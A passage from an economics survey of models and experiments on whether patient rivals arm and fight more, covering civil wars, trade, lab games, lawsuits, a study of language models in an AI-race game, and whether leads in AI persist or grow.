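At φ = 0.5, for example, the rivals keep 57% of their resources in the middle period and two thirds of the result in the last, or 38% overall, compared with the 50% that war would have left them. With three periods, a γ of only 3 is enough to make such a war worthwhile. A fourth period lowers the threshold value of φ for very large γ to about 0.33, so a war that destroys almost two thirds of output can be worthwhile. Raising γ increases what is left under peace and under war in the same proportion, whereas an extra period adds another round of arms spending, which occurs only under peace.

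### Armed peace with no last period

*Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2005) uses a model with no last period to explain long civil wars such as those in Angola and Colombia. In every period, both sides pay for arms, and then one side offers part of the prize to the other. If the other side refuses, they fight once. The winner takes all later prizes and never needs arms again.

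A simplified version has two equal sides, a prize of v in each period and arms that cost each side a per period. War destroys a share 1−φ of one period's prize. Once the sides have paid for their current arms, settling from now on is worth

v/2 + δ(v/2 − a)/(1−δ)

to each of them, and fighting is worth

φv/2 + δ(v/2)/(1−δ).

War pays when

aδ/(1−δ) > (1−φ)v/2.

The left side of the condition is the future arms spending that victory ends, and the right side is each rival's share of the destruction. McBride and Skaperdas obtain the same condition when the rivals have equal arms. Their version also allows one rival to have better odds of winning, but this doesn't affect the condition, because the rival with worse odds accepts a smaller offer.

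If a is an eighth of the prize v and war destroys half of one period's prize, war pays when δ is above two thirds. With only one period after the present, the left side would be aδ, which is at most v/8 and can't reach v/4, so war would never pay. The table gives the value of δ above which war pays, including for wars that destroy more than one period's prize.

| Loss from war, as a multiple of one period's prize | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
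|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms cost each side v/8 per period | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Arms cost each side v/50 per period | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.996 |

Sufficiently patient rivals would therefore accept any one-off loss. How patient they must be depends on how much they spend on arms during peace. If a period is a year and each side spends 2% of the prize on arms, a war that costs ten years' worth of the prize is worthwhile only at discount rates below 0.4%. If each side spends 12.5%, the same war is worthwhile at rates below 2.5%.

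This result depends on the destruction being one-off. If war reduces the prize by the same share in every later period, the condition becomes aδ > (1−φ)v/2, as it is with a single future period. With arms at v/8, rivals would then never fight a war that destroys more than a quarter of the prize, however patient they are. This limit disappears only if the economy recovers from war while the loser remains defeated.

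So far the cost of arms has been fixed. A smaller prize then makes war more likely, because there is less to destroy while the arms cost the same. This is one reason McBride and Skaperdas expect more wars in poor countries. When they let the sides choose how much to arm, both sides arm in proportion to the prize, so its size no longer affects the condition for war. Greater patience still makes war more likely.

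But when both sides choose their arms freely, each side that expects war spends as much on arms at once as it would have spent over an endless armed peace, in present value. At δ = 0.9, that is ten times what it would spend in one period of peace. War therefore saves nothing on arms overall, and both sides lose whatever it destroys. They may fight anyway, because they decide after paying for their current arms, when war can still save them future arms spending.

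A lack of money might keep rivals from arming on this scale, and so from going to war. McBride and Skaperdas point out that rebel groups have partly solved this problem by selling rights to minerals they do not yet control.

### Settlements that both sides want but cannot keep

Whether war is good for the rivals and whether they will fight are separate questions. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2015), in *Trade Openness and the Settlement of Domestic Disputes*, examined both in a model with no last period. Two groups in a small trading country dispute its land, perhaps for the oil under it. In each period they divide their labour between guns and useful work, then either share the land or fight over it. The loser of a war keeps its labour but never contests the land again.

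Suppose each group's labour is worth 100 per period, the land yields another 200, and war destroys a fifth of output in the period of fighting. Groups that settle each build 44 guns per period and have 156 left. The table gives the model's payoffs for this example. The second row shows what a group could gain by arming more heavily than its rival expects and then attacking.

| Total expected payoff to a group | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
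|---|---|---|---|
| Both settle in every period | 194 | 311 | 778 |
| It attacks a rival that has armed for settlement | 178 | 349 | 1,065 |
| Both arm for war and fight | 158 | 280 | 880 |

When δ is below about one third, a surprise attack does not pay, so settlement can last. When the groups are more patient, with δ between about one third and 0.63, both prefer settlement to a war for which both have prepared, but settlement fails because each would do better still by attacking a rival that expects to settle. When δ is above about 0.63, even a war that both expect is better than settlement.

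War can make both groups better off here because they run out of labour to turn into guns. The rivals in McBride and Skaperdas's version spend the whole future saving on arms in advance, but the labour limit prevents that here. When neither group reaches the limit, settlement is always at least as good as a war that both expect under Garfinkel and Syropoulos's formulas.

War is an equilibrium at every level of patience in this model, because either group can start a war alone and a group that expects war does best to arm for it. Patience affects whether settlement is also an equilibrium. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that greater patience makes it more likely that war is the only equilibrium, even where settlement would be better for both groups.

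They also find that a more destructive war does not always make settlement easier to sustain. When the groups are patient, settlement may hold only at intermediate levels of destruction. One likely reason is that groups planning to settle build fewer guns when war would destroy more, which makes each group easier to defeat in a surprise attack.

Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that the loser of a war cannot start another one later, and they concede that this assumption matters a great deal. If the loser could, the winner might have to spend more on arms than it would have under settlement, and fighting would lose its appeal. They justify the assumption by supposing that defeat ruins the loser's organisation and perhaps its will to fight.

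### Trade and unarmed peace

A country at war also loses trade with its enemy. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) adds this cost to a model of two countries. War ends trade between them for good, and its destruction persists into the second and final period. Peace is stable if both countries prefer it to war and neither would gain by attacking. Like the earlier work, the paper finds that peace is more likely to be stable when war is very destructive and the countries discount the future heavily.

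If war is destructive enough, peace is stable even when the countries gain almost nothing from trade. In that case, if both countries gain a great deal from trade, they can live in unarmed peace and keep the resources they started with. Otherwise, each arms to win a larger share in the bargaining.

Trade matters more when war is only moderately destructive. Large gains from trade can then make peace stable, possibly without arms. If the gains are small, only an armed peace is possible, and it may be stable only between countries of unequal size. Countries of equal size arm the most against each other, so each would save the most on arms by eliminating its rival. A small country has too few resources to mount a promising attack, and its larger neighbor can keep the peace with little spending on arms.

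This model has only two periods, so it also understates how much destruction patient rivals would accept. Suppose the countries are equal and gain nothing from trade. In peacetime, each puts half its resources into arms. A country gains from a surprise attack if war destroys less than 29% of resources when δ = 0.5, and less than 40% when δ = 1. With no last period, the limit rises to about 62% as δ approaches 1. It stays below 100% because the damage is permanent.

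### Rivals who cannot bargain

In the models so far, the sides can divide the prize after seeing each other's arms. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) studies two countries that cannot make such a bargain. In each period, both choose their arms at the same time, see each other's choices, and decide whether to attack. A war ends the game, and the winner gains some of the loser's future resources.

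When war costs little, the countries may arm heavily and fight at once to avoid paying for arms later. When war costs a lot, they can stay unarmed, because even a guaranteed victory would not be worth the cost. The table applies these conditions to two equal countries. The winner gains half of the loser's resources, the loser keeps nothing, and the ratio rule decides the war. Each country's direct cost of war is a percentage of its resources in one period.

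| Direct cost of war | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate war is an equilibrium up to | never | 12.5% | 47% | 146% |
| Unarmed peace is an equilibrium from | 21% | 50% | 75% | 117% |

When countries are more patient, immediate war is possible at higher costs and unarmed peace is harder to sustain. At δ = 0.7, the range of costs that allows immediate war overlaps with the range that allows unarmed peace. At a cost of 130%, for example, the countries might either stay unarmed or fight at once, depending on what each expects the other to do.

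At costs where neither immediate war nor lasting peace is an equilibrium, war breaks out at a random time. If both countries armed heavily, neither would attack, so each would be tempted to save money by arming less. But if both armed lightly, each would be tempted to arm heavily and attack. In equilibrium, each country chooses unpredictably among three types of arms level, which Jackson and Morelli call doves, hawks and deterrents. Doves are sometimes attacked, hawks sometimes attack, and deterrents are strong enough to discourage hawks from attacking.

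In this middle range, patience can make war less frequent. Jackson and Morelli show this for a version with three fixed levels of arms, if the direct cost of war is low. Wars occur only when a hawk meets a dove. Greater patience makes conquest more valuable, so a country is willing to arm as a hawk even when it is less likely to meet a dove. It also makes defeat worse, so a country will arm as a dove only if hawks are rarer. Hawks and doves therefore both become less common, and more countries choose the deterrent level.

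Suppose each country has resources of 100, the three levels cost 0, 10 and 20, and a hawk defeats a dove 90% of the time. A war costs each side 5, and the other terms are as in the table. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the chance of war in any one period from about 6% to 3%. Raising δ has this effect only while the middle level still deters hawks. If δ rises far enough, attacking even a well-armed country may be worthwhile.

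Whether peace lasts also depends on the timing of moves. In Powell's model, countries take turns to arm, so each can respond before the other changes its arms again, and peace can last indefinitely. Jackson and Morelli find that when countries choose arms at the same time and cannot bargain, an armed peace lasts forever only in exceptional cases. A chance to negotiate a binding settlement reduces the overall frequency of war but makes hawks more common. Hawks gain nothing from a settlement, because the payment they receive only makes up for not attacking. Doves do gain, so arming as a dove would become the better choice unless doves met hawks more often.

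### Fighting over who is in power

Patience can increase spending on arms even if nobody is ever eliminated. *Fighting against the Odds*, by Mehlum and Moene, studies struggles in which whoever controls the state has an advantage in the next struggle. McBride and Skaperdas report that in Mehlum and Moene's model this advantage increases arming, and that spending rises with the discount factor. The model does not distinguish between fighting and settling under the threat of a fight, so the result is about how much rivals spend on arms rather than how likely they are to go to war.

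A small example shows how this works. Two rivals compete in every period for office, which pays v. Each unit of the incumbent's effort counts as much as three units of the challenger's, so with equal spending the incumbent wins three times in four. Winning today therefore brings v plus a better chance tomorrow, and the gap between the value of winning and the value of losing is

D = v/(1 − δ/2).

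Incumbency raises the chance of winning the next contest from 25% to 75%, so this is the formula for a lasting prize with persistence of one half. Each rival spends 3D/16 in every period, which is 0.19v if they care only about the present (δ = 0), 0.25v at δ = 0.5 and 0.34v at δ = 0.9.

Without the incumbent's advantage, each rival would spend 0.25v at any level of patience. The advantage leads impatient rivals to spend less, because they respond only to how lopsided today's contest is, and patient rivals to spend more, because they also want the advantage for themselves. The loser competes again in the next period, so the effect doesn't depend on rivals being eliminated or on there being a last period.

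### When victory is incomplete

Most wars end without one side eliminating the other. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, calculated that 67 of the 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991 ended short of total military victory. They call elimination an "empirically untenable" explanation of how war resolves a commitment problem. If rivals fight because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain, but then settle while both can still fight, something other than elimination must have made the settlement credible.

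Their own explanation is that fighting uses up resources. Each side would like to deter a surprise attack by threatening a long war in response. While both still have a lot to lose, the threat is not credible, because after an attack both would want to settle quickly. As the war consumes their resources, the gain from continuing it shrinks. Eventually neither side has enough to gain from another surprise attack, and a settlement can last. By then, the total cost may exceed the value of what they were fighting over. This is a rival account of how wars end, but the model has no discounting, so it makes no prediction about patience.

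A settlement can still leave the loser too weak to compete for many years, so the historical count does not by itself refute the argument that victory saves on arms. What matters is how long the winner's advantage lasts. Return to the simplified model of armed peace, and suppose that the winner remains in control from one period to the next with probability ρ. Otherwise the loser recovers fully and the old rivalry resumes. Victory now saves arms only until the recovery, so war pays when

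aδρ/(1−δρ) > (1−φ)v/2.

With arms at v/8 and half of one period's prize destroyed, war is worthwhile only if δρ is above two thirds. If losers recover within three periods on average, no amount of patience makes this war worthwhile. Even if recovery takes ten periods on average, rivals will not accept a war that destroys more than 2.25 times one period's prize. Very patient rivals are willing to bear a one-off loss of any size only if defeat is permanent.

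Victory may also take more than one battle. McBride and Skaperdas model a war in which a side must get two victories ahead to eliminate its rival, and a side that is one ahead has a 75% chance of winning the next battle. They find armed peace more likely than when one battle decides the war, but patience still makes it less likely. In the simplified model, if each battle destroys half of one period's prize, equal rivals start such a war when δ is above about 0.85, compared with 0.67 when one battle is enough. Requiring more battles does not guarantee peace, because total victory is still the only way to stop paying for arms.

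New challengers affect the incentive to fight differently from defeated rivals who return. Suppose a defeated side never returns, but each period brings a 5% chance that a new, equally strong rival appears and stays. Arms again cost v/8, and war destroys a fifth of one period's prize. The original rivals then fight only if δ is between about 0.51 and 0.91. Less patient rivals care too little about future arms costs to fight to avoid them. More patient rivals prefer a certain, permanent half share, even though they must keep paying to defend it. If they fought, the winner would eventually have to share the prize with a newcomer, and the loser would get nothing forever.

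### When the loser can punish

A loser that recovers can also retaliate, so the standard argument that patience supports cooperation applies again. McBride and Skaperdas acknowledge that if losers survive, rivals might sustain disarmament by threatening to punish violations, though war would probably remain a possible outcome too. They think war is more likely because punishment strategies are complicated and often open to renegotiation. A punishment that the victim prefers to forgiveness would avoid the renegotiation problem.

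How long the victim needs to recover determines how patient unarmed rivals must be. Suppose that they share a prize equally, and that either could seize it all by secretly arming. The attacker keeps the whole prize until its victim recovers, which again fails to happen in any period with probability ρ. From then on they fight the one-shot contest in every period, for a net payoff of v/4 each. Neither side gains by attacking if

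δ ≥ 2/(3−ρ).

The table compares this threshold with the one for war between armed rivals, using the same numbers as before: arms at v/8 and a war that destroys half of one period's prize.

| Chance that the winner stays in control (ρ) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War is better than armed peace if δ is above | never | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Unarmed sharing can last if δ is at least | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.95 | never |

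When the winner stays in control only half the time, patience can support sharing but never makes this war worthwhile. If victory is permanent, patience can make the war worthwhile but never supports sharing. When the winner stays in control 90% of the time (ρ = 0.9), greater patience first makes war more attractive than armed peace and then, once the discount factor exceeds 0.95, also makes unarmed sharing possible. Rivals that patient could end up either at war or sharing unarmed, and their patience does not determine which.

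A longer horizon strengthens one part of the case that patience leads to conflict. The 38% cap on destruction comes from having only two periods. With more periods, patient rivals may fight much more destructive wars if victory is lasting and the damage is not. Patient rivals also still spend more when losers return, as long as winning gives some advantage in the next contest. But sufficient patience makes open conflict worthwhile at any one-off cost only if the winner never faces another contest, whether with the old rival or a new one.

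## What people do in experiments and what wars and lawsuits show

In a laboratory, researchers can change the chance that a game continues and see whether volunteers fight more or less. A higher chance has increased fighting in some games and reduced it in others. Researchers can't run the same test on governments, because they can't make one more patient and compare it with an otherwise identical one.

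### A split or a coin flip

McBride and Skaperdas tested their prediction on 72 students in Los Angeles. A computer paired each student with a series of partners. In each match, the two had 100 points per round, and each chose either to split them or to flip a coin for them. If both chose to split, each received 50 points a round and paid a fee of 30, which stood for the cost of arms. If either chose to flip, a fair coin picked the winner. The winner paid the fee and another 30 for the damage from fighting, which left 40 points in the first round, and got all 100 in every later round. The loser paid 30 and then got nothing.

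Students chose once per match, and the instructions did not mention war or weapons. The continuation probability was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Someone who cares only about expected points should split if this probability is below one third and flip if it is above.

| Continuation probability | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected points from splitting | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| Expected points from flipping | 5 | 55 | 155 |
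| Share of choices to flip | 27% | 63% | 66% |
| Share of pairs that settled | 51% | 13% | 8% |

The students' choices moved in the predicted direction, but by much less than the model implies. In theory, nobody should flip at 0 and everybody should flip at 0.5. About a quarter chose to flip at 0, where there was no future to gain, and a third still chose to split at 0.75, where flipping almost doubled the expected payoff. Pairs ended up in conflict more often than individual students chose it, because one student could impose a flip on the other. At 0, only one of the two students wanted to flip in 45% of pairs.

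These results fit a threshold anywhere between 0 and 0.5, because McBride and Skaperdas tested no values in between. Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.75 made no significant difference overall, as the model predicts for two values above the threshold. In one session, however, the share of flips rose from 51% to 73%. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that participants in that session may have disliked risk more than the others did. At 0.5, a flip gave an even chance of gaining 140 points on average or losing 30, so a cautious person might prefer the expected 40 points from splitting.

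The study's significance tests treat every choice as independent, although each student made four or eight choices at each probability. This overstates the certainty of the result, but individual students' behaviour also supports it. Of the 72 students, 39 flipped more often at both positive probabilities than at zero, while 16 flipped less often at one or both. Students who could explain afterwards why a longer match favoured flipping were much more likely to have behaved as predicted.

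The experiment supports the claim that patience favours war over armed peace. It does not test whether patient rivals arm more, because the students did not choose how much to spend on arms. Nor does it test whether patient rivals could have learned to disarm, because students who settled had to keep paying the fee of 30 and could not agree to drop it.

### Bargaining before a decline

Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested preventive war, where patience matters because one side expects to become weaker. In each round, one player proposed how to divide a prize of one point, and the other accepted or rejected the offer. After a rejection, each player lost 0.2 points and they entered a lottery for the prize in that round and all later ones. The responder had a 70% chance of winning this lottery in the first round but a 30% chance from the second round on. The chance of another round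 was 0.3 for 36 participants and 0.7 for another 36.

With these numbers, war is worthwhile for the responder if the continuation probability is above 0.5. If the probability is 0.3, the responder should accept any first offer of at least 0.73. If it is 0.7, even an offer of the full point doesn't make up for the coming decline.

Participants played 11 different partners, then played all 11 again. The first time, the continuation probability barely affected how often responders rejected the opening offer. The second time, responders rejected 51% of opening offers when the probability was 0.3 and 63% when it was 0.7, a difference just short of the usual threshold for significance (one-sided p = 0.08).

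Low offers partly explain why the gap was so small. At a probability of 0.3, proposers offered an average of only 0.63 in the second cycle, less than a responder should accept under the model, so many rejections may have been responses to poor offers. Among offers of 0.7 or more, responders rejected 35% at the lower probability and 61% at the higher one. This larger gap is stronger evidence for the model, though the comparison includes only the generous offers that some proposers chose to make.

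Experience seems to have brought play closer to the theory. Tingley also ran the game with a game theory class, half of whom played after a lecture on repeated games. Students who played after the lecture rejected offers 9 percentage points more often than those who played before it, but the uncertainty ranged from 5 points less often to 25 points more often. They do not seem to have misapplied the lecture's lesson about how repetition can support cooperation, which did not fit this game.

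A two-round version would not have shown the effect. With Tingley's numbers and a continuation probability of 0.7, the responder has no reason to fight if the game must stop after the second round, because the decline then lasts for only one round.

### Why longer games often bring cooperation

McBride and Skaperdas took their three continuation probabilities from Dal Bó, who found the opposite result in the prisoner's dilemma, where players choose to cooperate or cheat. The textbook case for patience is based on this game. Dal Bó also had people play games with a fixed, known number of rounds, equal to the average length of the open-ended games. The comparison showed that people responded to the chance of meeting again, not just to the larger number of rounds.

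Other experiments have found weaker effects. According to Tingley, Roth and Murnighan (1978) got conflicting results after small changes to the payoffs, and Palfrey and Rosenthal (1994) found that repetition only slightly increased contributions to a shared good. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) reviewed the later evidence in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. They concluded that cooperation is more likely when it can be an equilibrium, but becomes common only when it is also worth the risk for players unsure what the other will do. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation can be an equilibrium at a continuation probability of 0.5, but it is worth the risk only from 0.6 for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to cheat from the start or to cooperate until cheated.

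These findings are compatible with those on conflict because extra rounds favor cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and fighting in McBride and Skaperdas's game. In the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, an extra round is worth 3 points to a player who is still cooperating and 1 point to one whose cheating has ended cooperation. Each expected extra round therefore adds 2 points to the advantage of cooperating. In McBride and Skaperdas's game, an extra round is worth 20 points to each player after a settlement. After a fight, which is decided by a coin flip, it is worth 100 points to the winner and nothing to the loser, or 50 on average. Each expected extra round therefore adds 30 points to the advantage of fighting.

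Unlike a cheated player, the loser of a coin flip also cannot retaliate. But the games differ in other ways, such as the fee for peace and the single choice per match. None of these experiments varied the continuation probability in the same game with and without a permanent loser, so the explanation relies on comparing separate studies.

In an experiment reported in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict* (Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues, 2014), participants divided resources between producing and trying to take what others had. People who interacted repeatedly put much less effort into taking, because some groups stopped fighting, often after a violent start. To reach peace, players had to leave themselves open to attack and refrain from seizing a defeated opponent's resources. This gives some support to the view that repetition can restrain rivals even when they can fight, though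 the experiment compared repeated with unrepeated play rather than different degrees of patience.

### Prizes paid later

A continuation probability affects how long a game is likely to last, but it does not make anyone wait for the money. Deck and Jahedi (2015), in *Time Discounting in Strategic Contests*, varied when the winner received the prize. Under the ratio rule, a delay should reduce spending by the same percentage as it reduces the prize's present value. Deck and Jahedi found no evidence that contestants significantly discounted later prizes, although they did find the usual present bias in a separate experiment on individual choices.

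Researchers typically measure discounting in individual choices by asking how much extra money would persuade someone to wait. Deck and Jahedi point out that the reward in a contest also depends on what others do, so discount rates measured this way may not apply to contests.

People do respond to delays in some other strategic settings. Deck and Jahedi (2015), in *An Experimental Investigation of Time Discounting in Strategic Settings*, found that paying people two weeks later affected play about as much as a substantial cut in payoffs. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, two kinds of auction and a stag hunt, in which both players do best if they trust each other to join in. Kölle (2018) reports an implied discount rate of about 50% in an experiment on contributing to a shared good, much higher than is usual in individual choices. Delaying costs and benefits by the same amount did not change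 contributions.

Impatience therefore affects cooperation in some games but did not visibly affect spending in this contest. One possible reason is that contestants enjoy winning for its own sake, and they get that enjoyment at once even if the money comes later. The experiment may also have missed a modest effect. The result concerns only the delay before a single payment, so it leaves open whether people would spend more on a prize that pays out for longer.

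### People and language models in an AI race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play an idealised race to develop AI. They compared the models with people who had played the two-player version in an earlier study by Domingos and Han. In each round, every player chooses Safe, which moves them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moves them forward one and a half steps and earns them more in that round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and players who tie share them. The winner may then lose everything they have earned. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players who finish behind face no such risk.

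The incentive to take a small risk is strong even at the highest level. In a nine-round race between two players who always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player's expected payoff rises to about 99 points, because they win the whole prize with a 10% chance of a setback.

Domingos and Han found no clear difference between people facing the 60% and the 90% maximum. In exploratory analyses, players' later Unsafe choices were associated with their rival's last move, their position in the race and their own first move. Pham and colleagues tested seven models and found that those with similar overall rates of Unsafe play could respond quite differently to risk, a rival's moves and being ahead. Models could recall the rules correctly and still make mistakes about the state of the race or the expected payoffs. Supplying the correct arithmetic could change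 their later choices, so their moves are weak evidence of how they would play without these mistakes.

The experiment cannot show how patience affects racing, because its stopping rule never changes. Every race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine. The experiment can still show how players respond to risk and to each other when they don't know which round will be the last.

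Changing the stopping rule would not isolate patience either. A longer race would not make the prize last longer, because the winner receives it once, at the end. A longer race would also make a single Unsafe choice less dangerous. When the maximum risk is 90%, one Unsafe choice carries a 10% risk in a nine-round race and a 5% risk in an eighteen-round race.

### What volunteers do not face

In McBride and Skaperdas's experiment, losing a coin flip cost students 75 cents in two of the sessions and less than 40 cents in the third. The students started with enough points to avoid going broke, and they soon moved on to another partner. Good and bad luck would partly cancel out over 12 or 24 matches, so a dislike of risk would probably restrain rivals in a war more than it restrained the students.

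A continuation probability also differs from patience for someone who dislikes uncertainty about how long an income will last, though the two are equivalent for someone who cares only about expected amounts. With a continuation probability of 0.5, half of the matches end after one round, so many winners get only 40 points. A patient government that conquers a lasting prize may instead expect a fairly steady income, which it values less the later it arrives.

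In these experiments, both players also know the continuation probability and neither can change it. Real rivals can misjudge each other's patience. In Deck and Jahedi's study of delayed payments, people generally thought they were more patient than others. Rivals' own actions can also affect how long they survive or whether their leaders stay in office.

The volunteers were mostly students. Tingley sees no clear reason why political leaders would respond to the future in the opposite way, and suggests that people with more experience of shifting power might learn the game faster. This supports generalising the direction of the effect to leaders, but not its size.

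### Long wars

McBride and Skaperdas offer the First World War as an example of fighting for a lasting advantage. Misjudgement may help explain why the war began, but the fighting continued after trench warfare had made it clear that nobody would win quickly. They suggest each side kept fighting because it still hoped for long-term dominance. Some elites also wanted to keep or recover territory, such as Alsace and Lorraine, or gain it elsewhere in the world.

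Other scholars draw different lessons from the First World War. Axelrod argued that opposing units in the trenches restrained themselves because they faced each other for so long. Van Evera (1985) argued that cooperation between the powers broke down in 1914 partly because many Europeans expected a decisive struggle soon, which shortened the shadow of the future. Axelrod's account is compatible with McBride and Skaperdas's, since a unit in the trenches could not hope to eliminate the enemy opposite, whereas a government could hope for a victory that ended the rivalry. Neither account includes a measure of anyone's patience.

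The long stalemate also has explanations that do not require patient leaders. Both sides knew that the front was deadlocked, but neither knew how long the other's army and economy would hold out. In 1917, Russia's collapse gave the Central Powers new reason for hope, as America's entry into the war did for the Allies. Even a leader with a very short horizon could have preferred to fight on if he expected to lose office after a disappointing settlement.

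Civil wars raise the same difficulty. Like Powell, McBride and Skaperdas doubt that misjudgement can explain such long wars, which often lasted decades in medieval Genoa. They add that people fighting for an ethnic group or for religious salvation may care a great deal about the distant future. That is plausible, but such people may also refuse to compromise because they consider the cause sacred, and they would then keep fighting regardless of how they discounted the future.

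Arms budgets give a rough idea of how strong the incentive to escape armed peace might be. McBride and Skaperdas report that countries spent an average of about 2.5% of national income on their armed forces in 2007. Suppose two equal countries each spend that much solely because of the other, and victory would end the expense forever. The expected saving is worth half a year's income to each country at a discount rate of 5%, and two and a half years' income at 1%. War is then worthwhile only if it costs less than the expected saving. Most countries also arm for other reasons, so victory over one rival would save less.

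### Going to court

A court ruling can have lasting effects that a settlement lacks. McBride and Skaperdas argue that winning in court strengthens a party's rights in similar disputes later, while settling may encourage others to sue in the hope of a payment. In some legal systems, owners who never assert their rights can lose them.

In one model, a company or other long-lived defendant faces a new plaintiff in every period. Suppose that each plaintiff claims 100, the defendant has a 60% chance of winning in court, and a trial costs each side 10. The defendant also spends 10 on lawyers whenever someone sues, even if the case settles. A plaintiff will accept 30, the amount they would expect to get from going to court after paying for the trial. Settling therefore costs the defendant 40 in total, while a trial costs it 60 on average.

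If a win would deter all later suits, and a loss would lower the defendant's chance of winning later cases to 40%, a patient defendant should go to trial. Settling every case costs 40 per period. After a trial, the expected cost is 24 per period, because the defendant has a 60% chance of facing no further suits and a 40% chance of settling each later suit for 60. The later saving of 16 per period outweighs the extra 20 spent now if δ is above about 0.56.

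New challengers need not weaken the incentive to fight in a lawsuit, because a favourable ruling can deter future plaintiffs as well as the current one. But a military victory over one rival may do little to deter the next.

The usual explanation for trials is that one side knows something about the case that the other does not, which can prevent a settlement even in a dispute that will never recur. To test whether patience also matters, researchers could compare trial rates for defendants who expect many similar suits and those who expect only one. But companies that are often in court may also have better lawyers or lower costs per case, so a higher trial rate among them would not by itself show that patience was the cause.

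McBride and Skaperdas suggest that strikes, lobbying battles and price wars could work similarly, since each can change the two sides' later bargaining positions. They offer these as possible applications rather than as evidence.

### Measuring leaders' patience

Statistical evidence linking leaders' patience to arms or war is scarce, largely because nobody can observe how heavily a leader discounts the future. Fearon (1998) proposed that costly standoffs should be more common where leaders discount little, but noted that this would be hard to test because many things influence their discounting. Tingley cites similar doubts from Ripsman and Levy (2007), who studied British and French appeasement of Germany in the 1930s. They argued that democratic leaders' short horizons weaken the case for acting now against a future threat, but that these horizons are extremely difficult to measure.

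Bearce, Floros and McKibben (2009) tried to estimate the shadow of the future for a study of when states decide to bargain. They assumed it is longer when two states belong to more of the same international organisations, their economies are growing faster and elections are further away. Tingley welcomes the attempt but doubts that these indicators measure only the shadow of the future. Shared organisations may help states settle disputes, and growth can pay for weapons. An approaching election may shorten a leader's horizon, but it also changes how a war would affect the leader's chances of staying in office.

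Comparing leaders in their first and final terms has the same problem, because only first-term leaders still need to win votes. Fearon suggested looking at neighbours and at parties within one country, who can expect to deal with each other for a long time. But they also have more to fight over and can reach each other more easily, so frequent wars between them would not show that patience was the cause.

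## Whether leads in AI last, grow and reward patience

Nobody has measured how heavily AI companies, or the governments behind them, discount the future. There is more evidence about how long a lead in AI lasts and whether it grows. This matters because patient and impatient rivals put nearly the same value on a brief lead but very different values on a lasting one.

In a research race, a prize that pays v a year and that the winner loses at rate μ is worth v/(r+μ). Suppose that the leader's advantage also grows at rate g for as long as the lead lasts. The prize is then worth

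V = v/(r+μ−g).

The formula holds only while r+μ exceeds g. If g is higher, growth in the payments outweighs discounting and the risk of losing the lead, so their total value has no limit.

Suppose first that there is no growth (g = 0). If a lead lasts four months on average (μ = 3 a year), cutting r from 6% to 3% raises the prize by only 1%. If a lead lasts fifty years on average (μ = 2% a year), the same cut raises the prize by 60%. Under the ratio rule, each rival's spending rises by the same percentage as the prize.

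Growth makes patience matter more. The table shows the prize for a lead that the winner loses at 10% a year.

| Growth of the leader's advantage (g) | 0 | 5% | 8% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize at r = 6% | 6.3v | 9.1v | 12.5v | 25v |
| Prize at r = 3% | 7.7v | 12.5v | 20v | 100v |

Growth has to be extraordinarily fast to do the same for a short lead. The value of a four-month lead would respond to patience as much as that of a fifty-year lead only if the advantage grew about twentyfold each year. The prize is also unlimited only if growth never ends. If μ is 2% and the advantage grows at 10% a year for ten years and then levels off, the prize is worth 26v at r = 6% and 46v at r = 3%. Lowering r from 6% to 3% then raises the prize by about 74%, not much more than the 60% without growth.

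### How a lead might widen

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study of two rival economies that both use AGI, makes the most detailed case that leads can grow. It tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and computing hardware. On their own, the gaps usually shrink as the follower imitates and invests. But one gap can widen another. Wide use provides experience that improves the AI, better AI encourages wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

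When hardware is plentiful, the outcome depends on how strong these links are. Suppose that the gap in quality would close at rate e₁ by itself, and the gap in use at rate e₂. Each unit of the gap in use adds b a year to the gap in quality, and each unit of the gap in quality adds c a year to the gap in use. Both gaps widen if

bc > e₁e₂.

For example, if each gap would close at 20% a year by itself, the lead grows when b and c are both above 0.2. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it does not require AI that improves itself. If better AI speeds up the leader's research more than imitation helps the follower, e₁ is negative and the lead grows no matter how weak the other links are.

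A hardware shortage restrains the leader at first, because it can use only as much AI as its machines can run. It can also shut out a follower that cannot afford as many machines. Let e₃ be the rate at which the hardware gap would close by itself, and let s measure how strongly a gap in income widens the gap in hardware. When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, Sytsma's conditions imply that a lead grows if s is above

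e₁e₃/(b+e₁).

In one of Sytsma's examples, e₁ and e₃ are 0.15 and b is 0.2, which puts the threshold for s at about 0.064. Sytsma sets s at 0.05, so the lead eventually fades, but at only about 2% a year. If s were 0.07, the lead would grow.

Sytsma fixes savings rates in advance, so no one in the model chooses how much to invest, and patience has no effect. If the model included that choice, patience could affect growth. A patient leader might reinvest more of its income, which would raise s and could turn a fading lead into a growing one. More investment by a patient follower would have the opposite effect.

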